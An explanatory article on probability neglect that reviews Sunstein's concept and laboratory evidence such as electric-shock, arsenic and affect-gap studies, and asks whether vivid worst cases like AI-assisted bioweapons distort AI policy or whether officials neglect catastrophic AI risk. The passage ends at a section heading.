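# Probability neglect and whether frightening worst cases distort AI policy

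## What is probability neglect, and what is it said to do to AI policy?

Probability neglect is the tendency to respond to how bad an outcome would be with little regard to how likely it is. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named it in *Probability Neglect* (2002), where his examples included abandoned waste dumps, arsenic in drinking water and the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. The idea is now part of a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI) policy. One side says that the thought of a plague made with an AI system's help sways officials however unlikely it is, and the other says that officials barely react to catastrophic AI risk at all.

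Worst cases can be presented very concretely. In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small black box to a briefing in the office building next to the West Wing of the White House. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and by his account a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opens with the briefing, which alarmed White House officials, according to the notes to Bloomberg's podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*.

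The alarm persisted into 2026. When Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) privately asked AI leaders which risk worried them most, almost all named a pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. The column says this is plausible but "isn't a likely scenario", and that it influences every federal debate about how to review new models. In June 2026, the heads of rival AI companies signed a joint letter asking Congress for safeguards, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress* quotes the letter's warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers around biological weapons will erode. The quoted sentence gives no number for how likely this is.

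Critics complain that the numbers are missing. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni asks what the probabilities are, and how much the US government should spend on a remote chance when a future pandemic is much more probable. Hersman and Nelson (2026) make a narrower complaint in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*. Rebecca Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson accept that AI has lowered the barriers to engineering a pandemic. But they object that attention has centred on the lone terrorist with a virus, while state programmes, terrorist groups, chemical weapons and improvised explosives get far less.

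White House staffing on biosecurity is evidence on the other side. By the end of President Biden's term, as many as 30 people there worked on biological security. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), staffing cuts early in the second Trump administration depleted that expertise, in a field where officials increasingly feared what AI might make possible. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on the same reporting, says that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity, though by August 2026 the administration was trying to strengthen its defences again.

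The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, found a similar carelessness among scientists. In an editorial, the journal *Nature* had urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Price objected that the editors had dismissed an enormous harm without asking how sure they would need to be before doing so. Complaints like Price's may be the more common kind. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, six speakers argued that complacency and denial delay safety work, and two that fiction and culture condition people to fear AI. These counts don't show who is right.

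### Sunstein's definition

Sunstein claims that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people "focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood". He hedged this claim more than later users of the phrase "probability neglect" tend to. Large differences in likelihood often do change behaviour, he wrote, but by much less than the standard theory of rational choice predicts, and people pay more attention to likelihood when they can easily see what they could lose by ignoring it. People can also neglect probability without strong emotion. Most have no feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and will treat both as "small" even when the subject doesn't upset them. Sunstein interpreted a set of experiments with electric shocks, arsenic and nuclear waste as showing that fear makes this insensitivity worse.

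Probability neglect can also make people worry too little, which those who cite it against alarmism often leave out. Sunstein thought that people sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" instead of asking how likely harm is. They then worry too much about the situations they consider unsafe and not at all about the ones they consider safe, "even though the likelihood of harm, over a lifetime, is far from trivial". He expected government agencies to make both mistakes, ignoring some real risks and taking expensive action against others for little gain.

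This indifference matters more for a government than for a private person. Someone who faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of death may sensibly forget about it. But if 200 million people face the same chance, about 400 of them can be expected to die, and an official who ignores the risk as a private person would will overlook those deaths. So the concept alone gives no reason to presume that officials worry too much.

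### Expected loss

A reaction is too large or too small only relative to some standard. The usual standard is expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

Sunstein gives the example of a woman who faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 900 dollars, an expected loss of 90 cents. She might pay as much as 100 dollars to eliminate the risk. That could be reasonable, because people may have good reason to dislike a large loss more than in proportion to its size. The 900 dollars might be her rent, for example. If the chance falls to 1 in 100,000, the expected loss falls to 0.9 cents. If she would still pay as much as 100 dollars, she is neglecting the hundredfold drop in probability.

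The inconsistency does not depend on her being cautious or bold. The most she would pay is the sum at which a certain loss of 100 dollars seems exactly as bad to her as the gamble. Write D(100) for how bad it is for her to lose 100 dollars, and D(900) for how bad it is to lose 900. Then:

D(100) = probability × D(900)

At 1 in 1,000, this makes the loss of 900 dollars a thousand times as bad for her as the loss of 100, but at 1 in 100,000 it makes the same loss a hundred thousand times as bad. Both can't be true, so her price must be lower at the longer odds, by an amount that depends on how she feels about losses of different sizes. Economists call this price her willingness to pay, and most of the laboratory evidence on probability neglect comes from testing whether it changes with the odds.

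Price's slogan, "big bang, low bar", follows from the same multiplication of probability by harm. If a given expected loss deserves attention, a harm a thousand times larger deserves it at a thousandth of the probability. Price borrows a benchmark from commercial aviation, which by his rough count has one serious accident in 10 million flights, and offers it as a crude upper bound on the risk anyone should accept from an AI that threatens humanity. The principle is harder to dispute than the figure, and it means that taking an unlikely catastrophe seriously is not in itself probability neglect. It doesn't settle how much to spend, which also depends on how far the spending would lower the risk.

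*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, estimates the expected harm from AI-assisted biological attacks. It concludes that, under certain assumptions about what AI could teach science graduates, lone attackers would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Those assumptions may not hold, but critics can identify and challenge them.

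### Availability, affect and honest alarm

Several other things look like probability neglect from the outside, and a critic who confuses them will propose the wrong remedy.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overestimate the chance of an AI disaster. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) point out in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* that people may also underestimate the chance of an event that wipes out humanity, because nobody can recall one. Both are errors in estimating a probability, whereas someone showing probability neglect may estimate it correctly but not use the estimate.

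One way to distinguish probability neglect from the availability heuristic is to give people a credible estimate of the probability. An official misled by availability should change course on learning that the danger is a hundred times less likely than she thought, while one who neglects probability will accept the correction and carry on as before. Sunstein reasoned similarly that availability is a less likely explanation when people have received the probabilities and ignored them. He also conceded that the two are usually hard to separate outside the laboratory. A vivid story can both raise someone's estimate of the probability and make her care less about how likely the danger is.

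The affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the feeling it arouses, overlaps with probability neglect. Dread may raise a person's estimate of how likely a harm is, or it may stop them from asking how likely it is, and only the second is probability neglect. Pleasant feelings can have a similar effect. Sunstein's examples are alcohol, cigarettes and organic food, because people who like them tend not to think of the risks even when the probability of harm is not low. An official excited about AI could underrate its dangers in the same way.

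A person may also be alarmed because she believes the probability is high. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 12 per cent, even if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. According to Axios, a catastrophe here means more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage. If she accepts the 12 per cent estimate and demands a large effort, she is multiplying the harm by its probability, as the theory recommends. The estimate may be badly wrong, but that would be a forecasting error, which a better forecast would correct. An outside observer would find it hard to tell her from someone who ignores probability altogether, because both could sign a letter about "a real possibility".

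### What each side has to show

In this dispute, distortion means a gap between what people spend or do about a risk and what its probability and size would justify, caused by how they imagine the risk. Anyone who claims that frightening scenarios distort AI policy therefore has to show that the vivid scenario influenced the decision, that the decision would have been much the same at a far lower probability, and that the resulting effort exceeds what the best estimates justify.

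The scenario's influence is not obvious, though critics often treat it as if it were. According to Bloomberg, Casagrande's test tubes alarmed the officials who saw them, but that alone does not show that the alarm affected their decisions. Companies also have other motives. Hersman and Nelson suggest that AI developers took up biological and chemical risks out of both genuine concern and fear of legal liability, and a firm that tests its models to avoid liability is not reacting to an imagined plague.

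Showing that the odds made no difference is harder still, since nobody can rerun a decision with different odds. The best substitute is to see what officials do when the evidence about likelihood changes. Much of that evidence concerns uplift, the added ability to do harm that a person gains from using an AI system rather than other tools. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift and concluded that a ban on open-source language models would have been a severe overreaction. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the paper was right to base its judgment of the policy on measured uplift. If officials had pressed for such a ban equally hard before and after the finding, that would be evidence of neglect. Officials who relax when measured uplift is low and become stricter when it rises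 are attending to probability, even if their speeches are lurid.

The requirement of excess is there because a bad reason can lead to a good policy. Sunstein, who coined the term "probability neglect", thought that public fear and the government's response were both out of proportion to the threat from the 2001 anthrax letters. Yet he would not call extensive precautions unjustified, because the authorities faced an unknown probability of a major health problem. He added in a footnote that heavy spending on an unlikely event might be worthwhile, and gave protection against biological terrorism as an example. Critics now cite probability neglect against concern about that same threat.

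Those who claim that officials neglect catastrophic AI risk must meet the same standard in reverse. They must show that officials did less because of how they imagine the risk, perhaps as science fiction or as something with no precedent. They must also show that officials would have done about as little at a much higher probability, and that the effort falls short of what the best estimates justify. The depleted White House team is not enough evidence on its own, because a general drive to cut staff or a considered judgement that the work belonged elsewhere would have had the same effect.

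Both charges could be true at once. A government can spend too much on guarding against a lone virus-maker relative to other attackers, as Hersman and Nelson fear, and still spend too little on catastrophic AI risk as a whole.

Both charges depend on "the best estimates", which are poor for the largest risks. The most quoted figure is P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One essay on such numbers is titled *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If that is right, neither side can show that officials are doing too much or too little about extinction by multiplying its probability by its size. Sunstein anticipated this difficulty and allowed that where nobody can assign probabilities at all, it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin.

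## How good is the evidence that vivid outcomes drive out attention to likelihood?

The best-known test of whether willingness to pay changes with the odds comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Some participants imagined an experiment with a chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and others imagined one with a chance of a $20 penalty. The odds varied between groups. Each participant named the most they would pay to avoid taking part.

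The median participant would pay 1 dollar to avoid a 1 per cent chance of the penalty and 18 dollars to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For the shock, the medians were 7 dollars and 10 dollars. Making the shock 99 times as likely raised the price of avoiding it by less than half. If 10 dollars is a fair price for avoiding an almost certain shock, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents. Sunstein considered this the clearest empirical confirmation of his idea of probability neglect.

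The participants still cared somewhat about the odds. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, give the median price of avoiding a certain shock as 19.86 dollars, about twice the price of avoiding a 99 per cent chance of one. Rottenstreich and Hsee had made a narrower claim than neglect, that people facing an emotional outcome react strongly to a change from impossible to possible or from nearly certain to certain, but only weakly to changes in between.

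Another experiment in the same paper did not replicate. Forty people chose between 50 dollars and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35 per cent chose the kiss, but when they had only a 1 per cent chance of getting it, 70 per cent did. With 20 people in each group, that is a difference of seven choices. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a project to repeat 28 published experiments, put the same choice to 7,218 people. This time 51 per cent chose the kiss when it was certain and 47 per cent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in the atlas of replications kept by the open-science group FORRT, lists no other attempt to repeat the work.

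Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment, and a kiss is a pleasant prospect, so their result is not direct evidence about fear. The failure was also not unusual, since only about half of the 28 replications found a significant effect in the original direction. But the kiss and shock experiments tested the same theory, and the large kiss effect disappeared in a sample 180 times as big. It is therefore reasonable to trust the shock result less until someone repeats that experiment too.

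### Gruesome cancers

A shock and a fine are different harms, so people may treat them differently for reasons other than emotion. Sunstein's own experiment is more relevant to the dispute about frightening scenarios because it kept the harm the same and changed only the description.

Sunstein randomly assigned 83 University of Chicago law students to four groups and asked for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 1,000,000 for two groups and 1 in 100,000 for the other two. At each level, one group read a plain description and the other read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Students chose one of seven amounts, from nothing to 800 dollars or more. Zeckhauser and Sunstein later ran the same experiment on 67 students at Harvard Law School.

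| Cancer risk | Wording | Chicago: mean (median) | Harvard: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Plain | $71.25 ($25) | $59.21 ($25) |
| 1 in 100,000 | Plain | $194.44 ($100) | $241.25 ($100) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Gruesome | $132.95 ($100) | $211.67 ($200) |
| 1 in 100,000 | Gruesome | $241.30 ($100) | $250.00 ($100) |

Sunstein predicted that the odds would matter less to students who read the gruesome description. At Chicago, a tenfold rise in risk increased the mean payment by 173 per cent with the plain wording and by 81 per cent with the gruesome wording, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sunstein called the result "highly suggestive", which seems too strong. In dollars, the increases were similar, at 123 with the plain wording and 108 with the gruesome wording. The percentages differ mainly because the gruesome groups' mean payment was already higher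 at the lower risk. The gruesome wording raised the overall mean from about 130 to 188 dollars, but that effect was not significant either.

The Chicago students responded to the odds, but only weakly, under both descriptions. With the two descriptions combined, ten times the risk only about doubled what they would pay, from 104 to 221 dollars, a statistically significant increase. If a million people each paid 71.25 dollars to remove a one-in-a-million risk, they would spend about 71 million dollars to prevent one expected cancer. At 1 in 100,000, the same calculation gives 19 million. A government that followed these answers would spend far more per cancer prevented on the smaller risk.

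The Harvard results fit the prediction much better. With the plain wording, the mean payment quadrupled when the risk rose tenfold, and the increase was highly significant in a rank test. With the gruesome wording, the mean hardly moved and the median fell. Zeckhauser and Sunstein say the difference between the two wordings was also highly significant. (One sentence in their draft mistakenly attributes the significant increase to the gruesome wording, but the table and their shorter account, *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2009), make the correct reading clear.) But only 28 students read the gruesome version, 15 at the lower risk and 13 at the higher. With groups that small, failing to detect an effect of the odds is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

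Zeckhauser and Sunstein also returned to electric shocks with the same Harvard class. They asked students how much they would demand to accept a shock that was either certain or 1 per cent likely. If a student asked for less than the experimenters were offering, the experiment would go ahead at the experimenters' price, so students had no reason to overstate theirs. For a shock straight after class, the median demand was 50 dollars in both cases. For a shock a year later, the median was 100 dollars if the shock was certain and 50 dollars if it was 1 per cent likely, but again the difference was not significant. Zeckhauser and Sunstein had expected a year of waiting to raise the price by adding anxiety, but it made no significant difference.

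The experiment can't show that emotion made the students insensitive to the odds, because it had no unemotional loss for comparison. Someone who wants 50 dollars to take part in any unpleasant experiment would give the same answer whether the odds were 1 per cent or 100 per cent.

### Outrage, terrorism and alarming reports

*Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* (Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman, 1998) examined anger instead of gruesome description. The researchers compared responses to radiation from nuclear waste, which people blame on someone, with responses to radon, a radioactive gas that collects naturally in basements. People responded the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in 1,000,000 risk, but their responses to radon differed significantly with the odds. Even when the stated risks were identical, people found nuclear waste more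 threatening and were more willing to act on it.

The outrage had nearly as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. This could mean that outrage is very powerful, or that people react so little to risk figures that even a 4,000-fold change moves them only slightly. Showing people how the risk compared with normal levels helped somewhat, but outrage still had nearly the effect of a 2,000-fold increase in risk. Sandman and colleagues still thought such comparisons could reduce concern considerably if a trusted, neutral source supplied them, along with a scale of other risks and a standard for when to act.

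It is unclear how far this counts as probability neglect. Zeckhauser and Sunstein concede that people may want compensation for the outrage itself, in an amount that has little to do with the odds. People may also disbelieve a reassuring figure because they distrust its source, in which case it is reasonable not to react to it.

The economist Kip Viscusi found what he called an alarmist bias. As Sunstein describes the experiment, Viscusi gave people two conflicting accounts of a risk, one from government and one from industry, and varied which gave the higher figure. People treated the higher figure as more informative whichever side it came from. Sunstein suggests that information of any kind makes people think about the worst case. But someone who acts on the higher of two estimates is still using a probability, though perhaps a wrong one. Viscusi's finding helps explain why alarming claims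 persuade people, but it is weaker evidence that people disregard likelihood once they know it.

A similar doubt applies to an often-repeated result about flight insurance. *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) found that consumers making hypothetical purchases would pay more for cover against losses from terrorism than from all causes, although "all causes" includes terrorism. The vivid word evidently produced this inconsistency. Sunstein thinks "terrorism" evokes images of disaster that crowd out thoughts about probability. But the availability heuristic would explain the result equally well, since the word brings attacks to mind and could make one seem more likely.

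### Are small probabilities just hard to judge?

People often overlook probability even when nothing frightens them. Sunstein cites research in which people deciding whether to buy a warranty did not spontaneously mention the chance that the product would need repair. In other research he cites, people making hypothetical managerial decisions rarely asked for probabilities. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) describes an insurance experiment in which many participants bid nothing for cover against an unlikely loss.

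In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) used the example of accidents at a chemical plant to study this problem. According to Sunstein, the average insurance premium that people would pay did not vary between risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000, and was about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Each participant considered only one risk.

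Kunreuther and colleagues explain this by evaluability, an idea from Christopher Hsee, who also co-wrote the shock study. People find it hard to judge a quantity when they have nothing to compare it with, so someone who sees only 1 in 100,000 has no reason to answer differently from someone who sees only 1 in 10,000,000. Kunreuther and colleagues tried comparisons with risks such as fatal car accidents, and concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell low probabilities apart, including comparison scenarios at other points on the scale.

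Evaluability could account for much of what Sunstein found. Both of his arsenic risks were tiny, and each student saw only one of them, so we would expect even calm students to respond weakly to the odds. Evaluability doesn't explain why a gruesome description should weaken the response further, but the evidence from Chicago that it did was poor.

In the studies that Sunstein reviews, people often fail to respond properly to probabilities even when they consider several together, so a lack of comparison doesn't fully explain the problem. In one survey, more than 40 per cent of respondents would pay the same to reduce a risk of death despite a large variation in its probability. In another, people would pay only 20 per cent more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although standard theory implies they would pay about three times as much. One study of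 hazardous waste found that people would pay less for a larger reduction in risk. Emotion may have played a part, since these surveys concerned death, injury and illness, but people may also have found the figures meaningless even side by side.

The shock experiment is the hardest result for evaluability to explain. Almost everyone can tell 1 per cent from 99 per cent without help, and the participants who faced the 20-dollar penalty plainly did, so unfamiliar numbers can't be why the others priced the two chances of a shock so similarly.

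Besides emotion, another remaining explanation is that money is easier to combine with a probability because it is already a number, as McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) argue in *Valuing Money and Things*. People can easily work out 1 per cent of 20 dollars. To do the same for a shock, they must first put a price on it, and they may not bother.

### The affect gap

*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) is the best test of these explanations. It compared each person's choices about emotional outcomes with their choices about money, and matched the stakes for each person.

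Participants first said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. They then chose one drug from each of several pairs, in which the drugs had different side effects with different probabilities. They also chose between lotteries that matched the drugs, except that each side effect was replaced with the amount of money the participant would pay to avoid it.

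Suppose someone would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A brings a 15 per cent chance of fever, and drug B a 10 per cent chance of insomnia. In money, A is a 15 per cent chance of losing 20 francs, an expected loss of 3 francs, and B is a 10 per cent chance of losing 25, an expected loss of 2.50. A person who multiplies should choose B in both versions. A person who follows the maximin rule ignores the probabilities and will choose A, because the fever is the lesser harm. (Pachur and colleagues call the rule "minimax", because it minimises the largest loss.)

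In the first study, 40 participants reversed their preference between the drug and money versions of a problem 46 per cent of the time on average. In a second study, which replaced side effects with pleasant hotel amenities such as a sea view or free cocktails, 80 participants did so in 37 per cent of cases. In a third, which returned to side effects, 96 participants did so in 43 per cent. Pachur and colleagues also worked out which rule best fitted each person's choices. For the hotel amenities, the rule that ignores probability is to choose the option with the best possible prize.

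| Outcomes compared with money | Best fit: expected value (money / emotional) | Best fit: ignoring probability (money / emotional) |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects, first study | 60% / 30% | 5% / 45% |
| Hotel amenities | 94% / 59% | 4% / 39% |
| Side effects, third study | 73% / 20% | 21% / 76% |

The remaining participants were guessing or using some other rule. Their share did not differ significantly between money and emotional outcomes in any of the three studies, so carelessness in choosing between drugs does not seem to explain the gap alone.

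These figures may overstate how completely people disregard probability. In the third study, participants had to click on boxes to reveal the outcomes and probabilities. With money at stake, they opened probability boxes 5.5 times per problem on average, about as often as outcome boxes. When choosing between drugs, they opened both less often, with averages of 4.0 times for probability boxes and 4.5 for outcome boxes. But people who ignored probability would have little reason to look it up four times. The maximin rule may fit the choices of many people who gave probability a little weight.

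Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, tried to separate ignoring probability from giving it a distorted weight. They had 82 students make 44 choices about side effects and 44 matched choices about money. As the alternative to maximin they used prospect theory, a model of choice in which people multiply the value of each outcome by a weight that depends on its probability p:

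weight(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

When γ and δ both equal 1, the weight is simply the probability. A lower γ makes people less sensitive to differences in probability, and a higher δ raises the weight across the board. Among the students who saw side effects without prices, γ averaged 0.49 and δ averaged 1.72 for money, compared with 0.34 and 5.58 for side effects. At those values, a 1 per cent chance of losing money gets a weight of about 0.15 and a 99 per cent chance about 0.94, roughly six times as much. For a side effect, the weights are about 0.54 and 0.96, less than a twofold difference. The model can therefore produce a pattern much like that in the shock prices without anyone ignoring probability.

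For choices about money, prospect theory best described 95 per cent of these students. For choices about side effects, it best described only 29 per cent, and maximin best described 31 per cent. Neither model described the remaining 40 per cent better than chance. At most, this is evidence that emotional outcomes lead a minority to ignore probability.

Suter and colleagues also tested McGraw's explanation by showing about half of the students, next to each side effect, the price they had put on it. If the gap arose because side effects lack numbers, the prices should have narrowed it, but students reversed their preferences just as often. Students were also less sensitive to the probability of losing money when they found the loss upsetting. That seems to favour emotion as the explanation, but the upsetting losses were much larger, with a median of 200 francs against 15, so the difference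 in sensitivity may be due to the size of the loss.

These studies support a weaker claim than Sunstein's. People give probability less weight when an outcome arouses feeling than when it is a matched sum of money, and some appear to ignore it. Philips, Pachur and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, still describe the reasons for this change of strategy as not yet understood. The studies also compared different kinds of outcome, rather than vivid and dull descriptions of the same outcome. Sunstein's arsenic experiment and its Harvard repeat did compare descriptions, but their results differ on whether the description changes how much the odds matter. There is therefore less evidence that a lurid description makes people ignore likelihood than that a dreadful outcome does.

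### From the laboratory to public risks

Nearly all of these results concern what people say they would do. The Basel participants did not have to take a drug that might cause memory loss, and the Chicago students did not pay for cleaner water. Sunstein expected markets to reduce the neglect of small probabilities, because enough buyers and workers would notice differences in risk to move prices. He found no clear data on whether wages reflect small differences in risk, but noted that several studies suggest they do, and that car prices reflect differences in the chance of serious harm in an accident. He also cited a study in which frequent flyers were willing to spend less money and waiting time than other people to reduce a small risk of an air disaster. They would face the expense and delay on every trip, which may have made them think about the odds.

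The participants were also mostly students and other lay people deciding about risks to themselves, so the experiments don't establish whether officials respond the same way. An official deciding how to protect a population is acting for other people rather than for her own peace of mind, and usually has to consider other uses for the money. Experimenters also state the probability and expect participants to accept it, whereas the chance of an AI-assisted attack is disputed, so an official may have no agreed figure to neglect. The affect-gap studies used probabilities of 0.3 per cent and above, so they provide little direct evidence about risks of one in a million.

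Feelings may be less sensitive to probability than decisions are. In experiments where people waited for a painful shock, their bodily arousal depended on the shock's stated intensity but not on its probability. In another experiment, the most people would pay for risky investments depended on the chances of gain and loss, while their reported worry hardly did. An official could likewise be badly frightened by a briefing regardless of the odds, but still consider them when deciding what to do.

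## Do officials make the same mistake as the public?

Probability neglect can shape policy even when the official in charge weighs the odds correctly, because she may be responding to voters who don't. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think governments overreact to fearsome risks partly because they must respond to the public and partly because of their own tendencies. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) consider it understandable when emotion overwhelms analysis in ordinary people but inappropriate in officials. How often this happens among officials is harder to establish.

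### From public fear to public spending

Probability neglect reaches policy most directly through public demand. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) argued that the legal system often responds to the public's neglect of probability with rules that may be unjustified or even counterproductive. Patt and Zeckhauser (2001), in *Behavioral Perceptions and Policies Toward the Environment*, recount a similar pattern that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described in its own work in 1987. Toxic waste dumps, which people feared, received ample federal money, while indoor air pollution went largely unnoticed although it was statistically much more dangerous. The EPA published this comparison itself, so it knew about the mismatch.

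Responding to fear is not always a mistake. Sunstein counts fear as a harm in itself, and thinks a government should reduce even unjustified fear when the benefits exceed the costs. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare airport screening to mounted police, whose hoof clops may reassure people better than a squad car does, even if the squad car catches more criminals. An official who knows that an attack is very unlikely could therefore still have a reason to spend money guarding against it. But if long security queues lead people to drive instead of fly, more of them may die on the roads.

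Fear can also spread through what Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, call an availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which people's public statements of a belief make it seem more plausible to others, who then repeat it. Some people join in because they know little and assume that others know more, and some because they want to avoid disapproval, despite their private doubts. Kuran and Sunstein call the people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They can be activists, companies or officials, and many sincerely believe in the danger.

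In one common pattern, an interest group gives information to members of Congress, who hold hearings where the group testifies. Journalists spread the message, citizens write and phone in, and eventually Congress or an agency acts. The new law gives the group more chances to raise the alarm. Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump. Commentators in the late 1970s likened it to the Vietnam War, and newspapers reported dioxin at 250 to 5,000 times the level the EPA considered safe.

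A cascade mostly raises people's estimates of how likely a harm is, so it is not itself probability neglect. An official who suspects that the estimate is inflated but votes for the law anyway is protecting her reputation. Social pressure can also suppress concern. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a society in which global warming is serious but people treat anyone who stresses it as a fanatic, so others who think it is serious stay quiet. In that society, a campaign that broke the silence would do good, even if it relied on a striking image.

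The credit officials earn for acting can also lead them into this mistake. In *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) observe that people like to act, often for good reasons. Action bias arises when people carry this preference into situations where those reasons don't apply. In surveys about hypothetical environmental decisions, people who could help only one of two sites preferred improving one to stopping the other from getting worse, although the wording made it arbitrary which site was which. Some chose a gain even when it meant imposing a loss.

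Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect the bias to be stronger when people can earn credit, but it also appeared in the surveys, where respondents had no voters to please. An official with this bias would favour a conspicuous new programme after a scare. But if she also prefers improving things to keeping them from getting worse, she may have little enthusiasm for preventing a disaster that has never happened.

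Routine procedure can even cause overreaction without any emotion. Agencies often add a safety margin to each step of a calculation. If an analyst doubles five uncertain quantities to be safe and then multiplies them, the estimated risk is 32 times too high. Patt and Zeckhauser warn in a 2001 chapter that agencies can therefore do more about complicated new risks than about simpler ones that are more dangerous. An estimate for an AI-assisted attack could contain the same error because it involves a long chain of uncertain steps.

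Experts also err in the other direction. When Patt and Zeckhauser asked thousands of students for ranges that should contain the true value of some quantity 98 per cent of the time, the true value fell outside the range more than a third of the time. They cite work showing that professional financial analysts also consistently underestimate the probability of rare events. An adviser this confident that events will take their normal course would give an official too little warning of a catastrophe.

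### Experiments on politicians and analysts

Serving politicians have taken part in experiments on choice, though not on probability neglect itself. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave incumbents in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same tasks as samples of ordinary citizens. In one task, a well-known problem about a disease outbreak, participants chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected result. The problem described the results to some participants as gains (lives saved) and to others as losses (deaths).

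*Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* gives the results for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens. Among politicians, 41 per cent chose the gamble when they read about gains and 80 per cent when they read about losses. The figures for citizens were 36 and 71 per cent. The wording changed both groups' choices by about the same amount, and politicians were somewhat more willing to gamble under either wording.

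In another task, a government loan programme had returned less than promised and its managers wanted another 100 million dollars. Of 382 politicians, 84 per cent would extend the programme, compared with 71 per cent of 4,415 citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as politicians being more inclined to keep spending because of past losses. But politicians were no more willing to extend the programme when it had lost 200 million dollars than when it had lost 50 million (81 and 86 per cent), so they may have just liked it more than citizens did.

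Neither task varied how likely a bad outcome was, so neither can show whether politicians neglect probability. But the results do weaken the assumption that experience in office protects people from common errors of judgment. An official who responds differently to the words "saved" and "lost" could plausibly respond to a gruesome description too.

The most relevant experiments on likelihood are in *A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011). The researchers first asked 60 undergraduates how the US Department of Homeland Security should choose which terrorist attacks to guard against. Just over half wanted it to balance likelihood against consequences, another 27 per cent wanted it to concentrate on the most likely attacks, and nobody wanted it to concentrate on the most upsetting ones. In principle, these students agreed with the theory of expected loss.

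Even specialists' budget priorities seemed to follow blame more closely than likelihood. McGraw and colleagues surveyed 293 members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose field is the formal weighing of probabilities and outcomes. One group rated how much they would blame the government for failing to stop each of 14 attacks, and the other rated how likely each attack was. Everyone then rated how much budget priority each attack should get. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, budget priorities had an average correlation of 0.63 with blame but only 0.23 with likelihood. For analysts with doctorates and at least ten years' experience, the correlations were 0.73 with blame and 0.20 with likelihood.

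A person who multiplied probability by harm could produce much the same pattern. In a later study, members of the public rated 12 attacks, from a strike on financial computer networks to a nuclear explosion in a city. Their average budget priorities had a correlation of 0.94 with severity and no significant relationship with likelihood. But the attacks differed enormously in harm, and a seven-point scale of likelihood can't capture differences in probability large enough to offset those differences in harm. McGraw and colleagues found that combining likelihood with severity didn't predict the budget priorities any better, but 12 attacks are too few for a strong test.

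Their last study is more informative because it varied what people knew. Some of the 180 participants saw a ranking of the 12 attacks by likelihood. The researchers said it came from anti-terrorism experts, but it came from 20 people in the same kind of survey panel. Budget priorities had almost no relationship with likelihood when participants didn't see the ranking, but the correlation was 0.67 when they did. People's apparent indifference to the odds therefore looks more like inattention than an inability to think about likelihood when afraid. However, the groups had only about 18 people each, and the change was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test.

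People who saw the ranking blamed the government just as much for failing to stop an unlikely attack as for failing to stop a likely one.

### Blame and short terms of office

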